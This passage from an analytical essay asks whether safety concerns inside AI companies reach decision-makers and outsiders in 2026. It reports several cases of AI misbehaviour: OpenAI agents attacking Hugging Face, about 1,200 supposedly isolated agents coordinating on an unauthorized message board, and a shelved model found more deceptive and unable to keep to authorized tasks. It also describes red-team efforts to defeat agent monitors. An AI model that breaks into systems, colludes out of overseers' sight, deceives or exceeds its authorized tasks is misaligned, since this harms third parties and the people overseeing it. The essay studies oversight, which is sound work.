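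| Speed of AI research, November | Internal data and about fifteen staff interviews over eleven weeks | Redact non-public information, while METR could say that it had |

Other developers have accepted some scrutiny. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models. Each company could choose which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control over the report.

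Even the November assessment had limits. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. An evaluator who depends on records the company selects may miss deliberate deception. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its practices at the time would not be robust to a developer trying to game a review.

METR does not accept payment from the companies, though they give it free use of their models. METR says it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can operate without their money. But it needs their permission to do this work, and it noted that it might lose access in the future if it criticized redactions. One member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

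### Why a gap in public does not prove silence inside

When a company's public account is rosier than its records, the records can suggest that employees were willing to speak up, even though outsiders may suspect they were afraid to. In the private version of the report, Anthropic admitted that its speedup might exceed two, so senior people could read this, but the public version left it out. Similarly, Google says it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before the public saw any results, and Leike took his complaint about compute to a senior executive. At Cruise, leaders knew about the dragging while the company's statements omitted it.

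Organizational silence, by contrast, would make a company's private account as optimistic as its public one, and evaluators would learn of the missing doubts only by talking to the people who had them. METR's interviews at Anthropic are slightly reassuring. Brinsa reports that staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI, which suggests that they were not all repeating an official line. But the fifteen or so interviews were about research speed and did not test whether people withhold safety concerns. METR surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI tools earlier in 2026, and it could use a survey of that size to ask whether workers had ever left a worrying result out of a report.

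### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

There is also evidence that safety information does reach outsiders, though some of it emerged when companies were under heavy external pressure. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the attack. They found, embarrassingly for OpenAI, that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorized message board.

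OpenAI showed some candor by opening those records. But the victim was another company and the attack was already public, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet and had good reason to be seen cooperating. The researchers called their investigation "brief," NPR reports. It mainly concerned what the agents did, so it reveals little about whether employees had felt able to raise concerns beforehand. At least two employees reportedly had raised concerns, and executives did not act on their warning.

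OpenAI let one employee each from METR and Redwood spend three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors its internal agents, and in October METR reported several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working system, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. A METR employee had tested Anthropic's monitoring in the same way in March and also found new weaknesses.

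### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorized.

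People inside OpenAI found bad results, and those results reached decision-makers, who stopped the model's release despite the commercial cost. This is the strongest recent evidence against the fifth link, in which decision-makers approve something because they lack safety information. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Outside pressure probably contributed. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, another incident would have been very damaging, and executives may have listened to a warning they would have overruled a year earlier. But pressure doesn't explain how the test results reached them in the first place. Astra is also weak evidence of what happens to vaguer doubts, which are easier to leave out of a report than a failed test.

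### Employees who spoke in public

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for "pacing," meaning slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. The number of signatures suggests that the workforce was not too frightened to criticize its industry.

But the signatories were giving an opinion about policy, which is safer than disclosing that a particular product failed a test, and signing with a thousand others is safer than objecting alone. At least one boss also held a similar view, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged the industry in September to improve its models more slowly. Employees may also sign a public letter because internal complaints have achieved nothing, so the letter can't show that reporting problems to managers works.

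On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Two current Anthropic employees replied publicly that they agreed.

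Those two replies are better evidence about Anthropic's norms than the resignation, because the employees who wrote them still had jobs to lose and evidently accepted that risk. The publicity may have protected them, since firing either one that week would have drawn wide news coverage, and Fortune's article appeared too soon to show how the company treated them afterward. Two people also can't represent colleagues who agreed with Coxon but said nothing. About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, for reasons the two sides dispute, and employees elsewhere may have become more cautious.

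In his warning, Coxon objected to the companies' priorities rather than revealing a hidden test result. The companies' leaders knew about these priorities and had largely chosen them. Four days after his posts, Amodei published his call for a slower pace, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. The timing suggests public alarm influenced at least some of what the companies did that month.

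### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller experiments would continue.

Anthropic chose to delay alone even though it had given up its commitment to pause alone. That counts in its favor, though the delay is voluntary and Anthropic can end it at any time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

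The decision also followed weeks of criticism. METR had published its findings on 5 November, and on 18 November the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" as it prepared to go public. Amodei did not say in his announcement whether a particular warning from staff led to the delay. The delay is therefore weaker evidence about upward reporting than OpenAI's shelving of Astra, for which the company identified the tests the model had failed.

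A less prominent disclosure is harder to attribute to outside pressure. In its August risk report, Anthropic admitted to a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content. It also revised its assessment of chemical and biological risks for the worse, according to a cybersecurity blog post titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The admission was part of a 186-page document, and no outsider is known to have been asking about the gap. The same report understated how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, but it included an unflattering fact that the company could probably have kept to itself.
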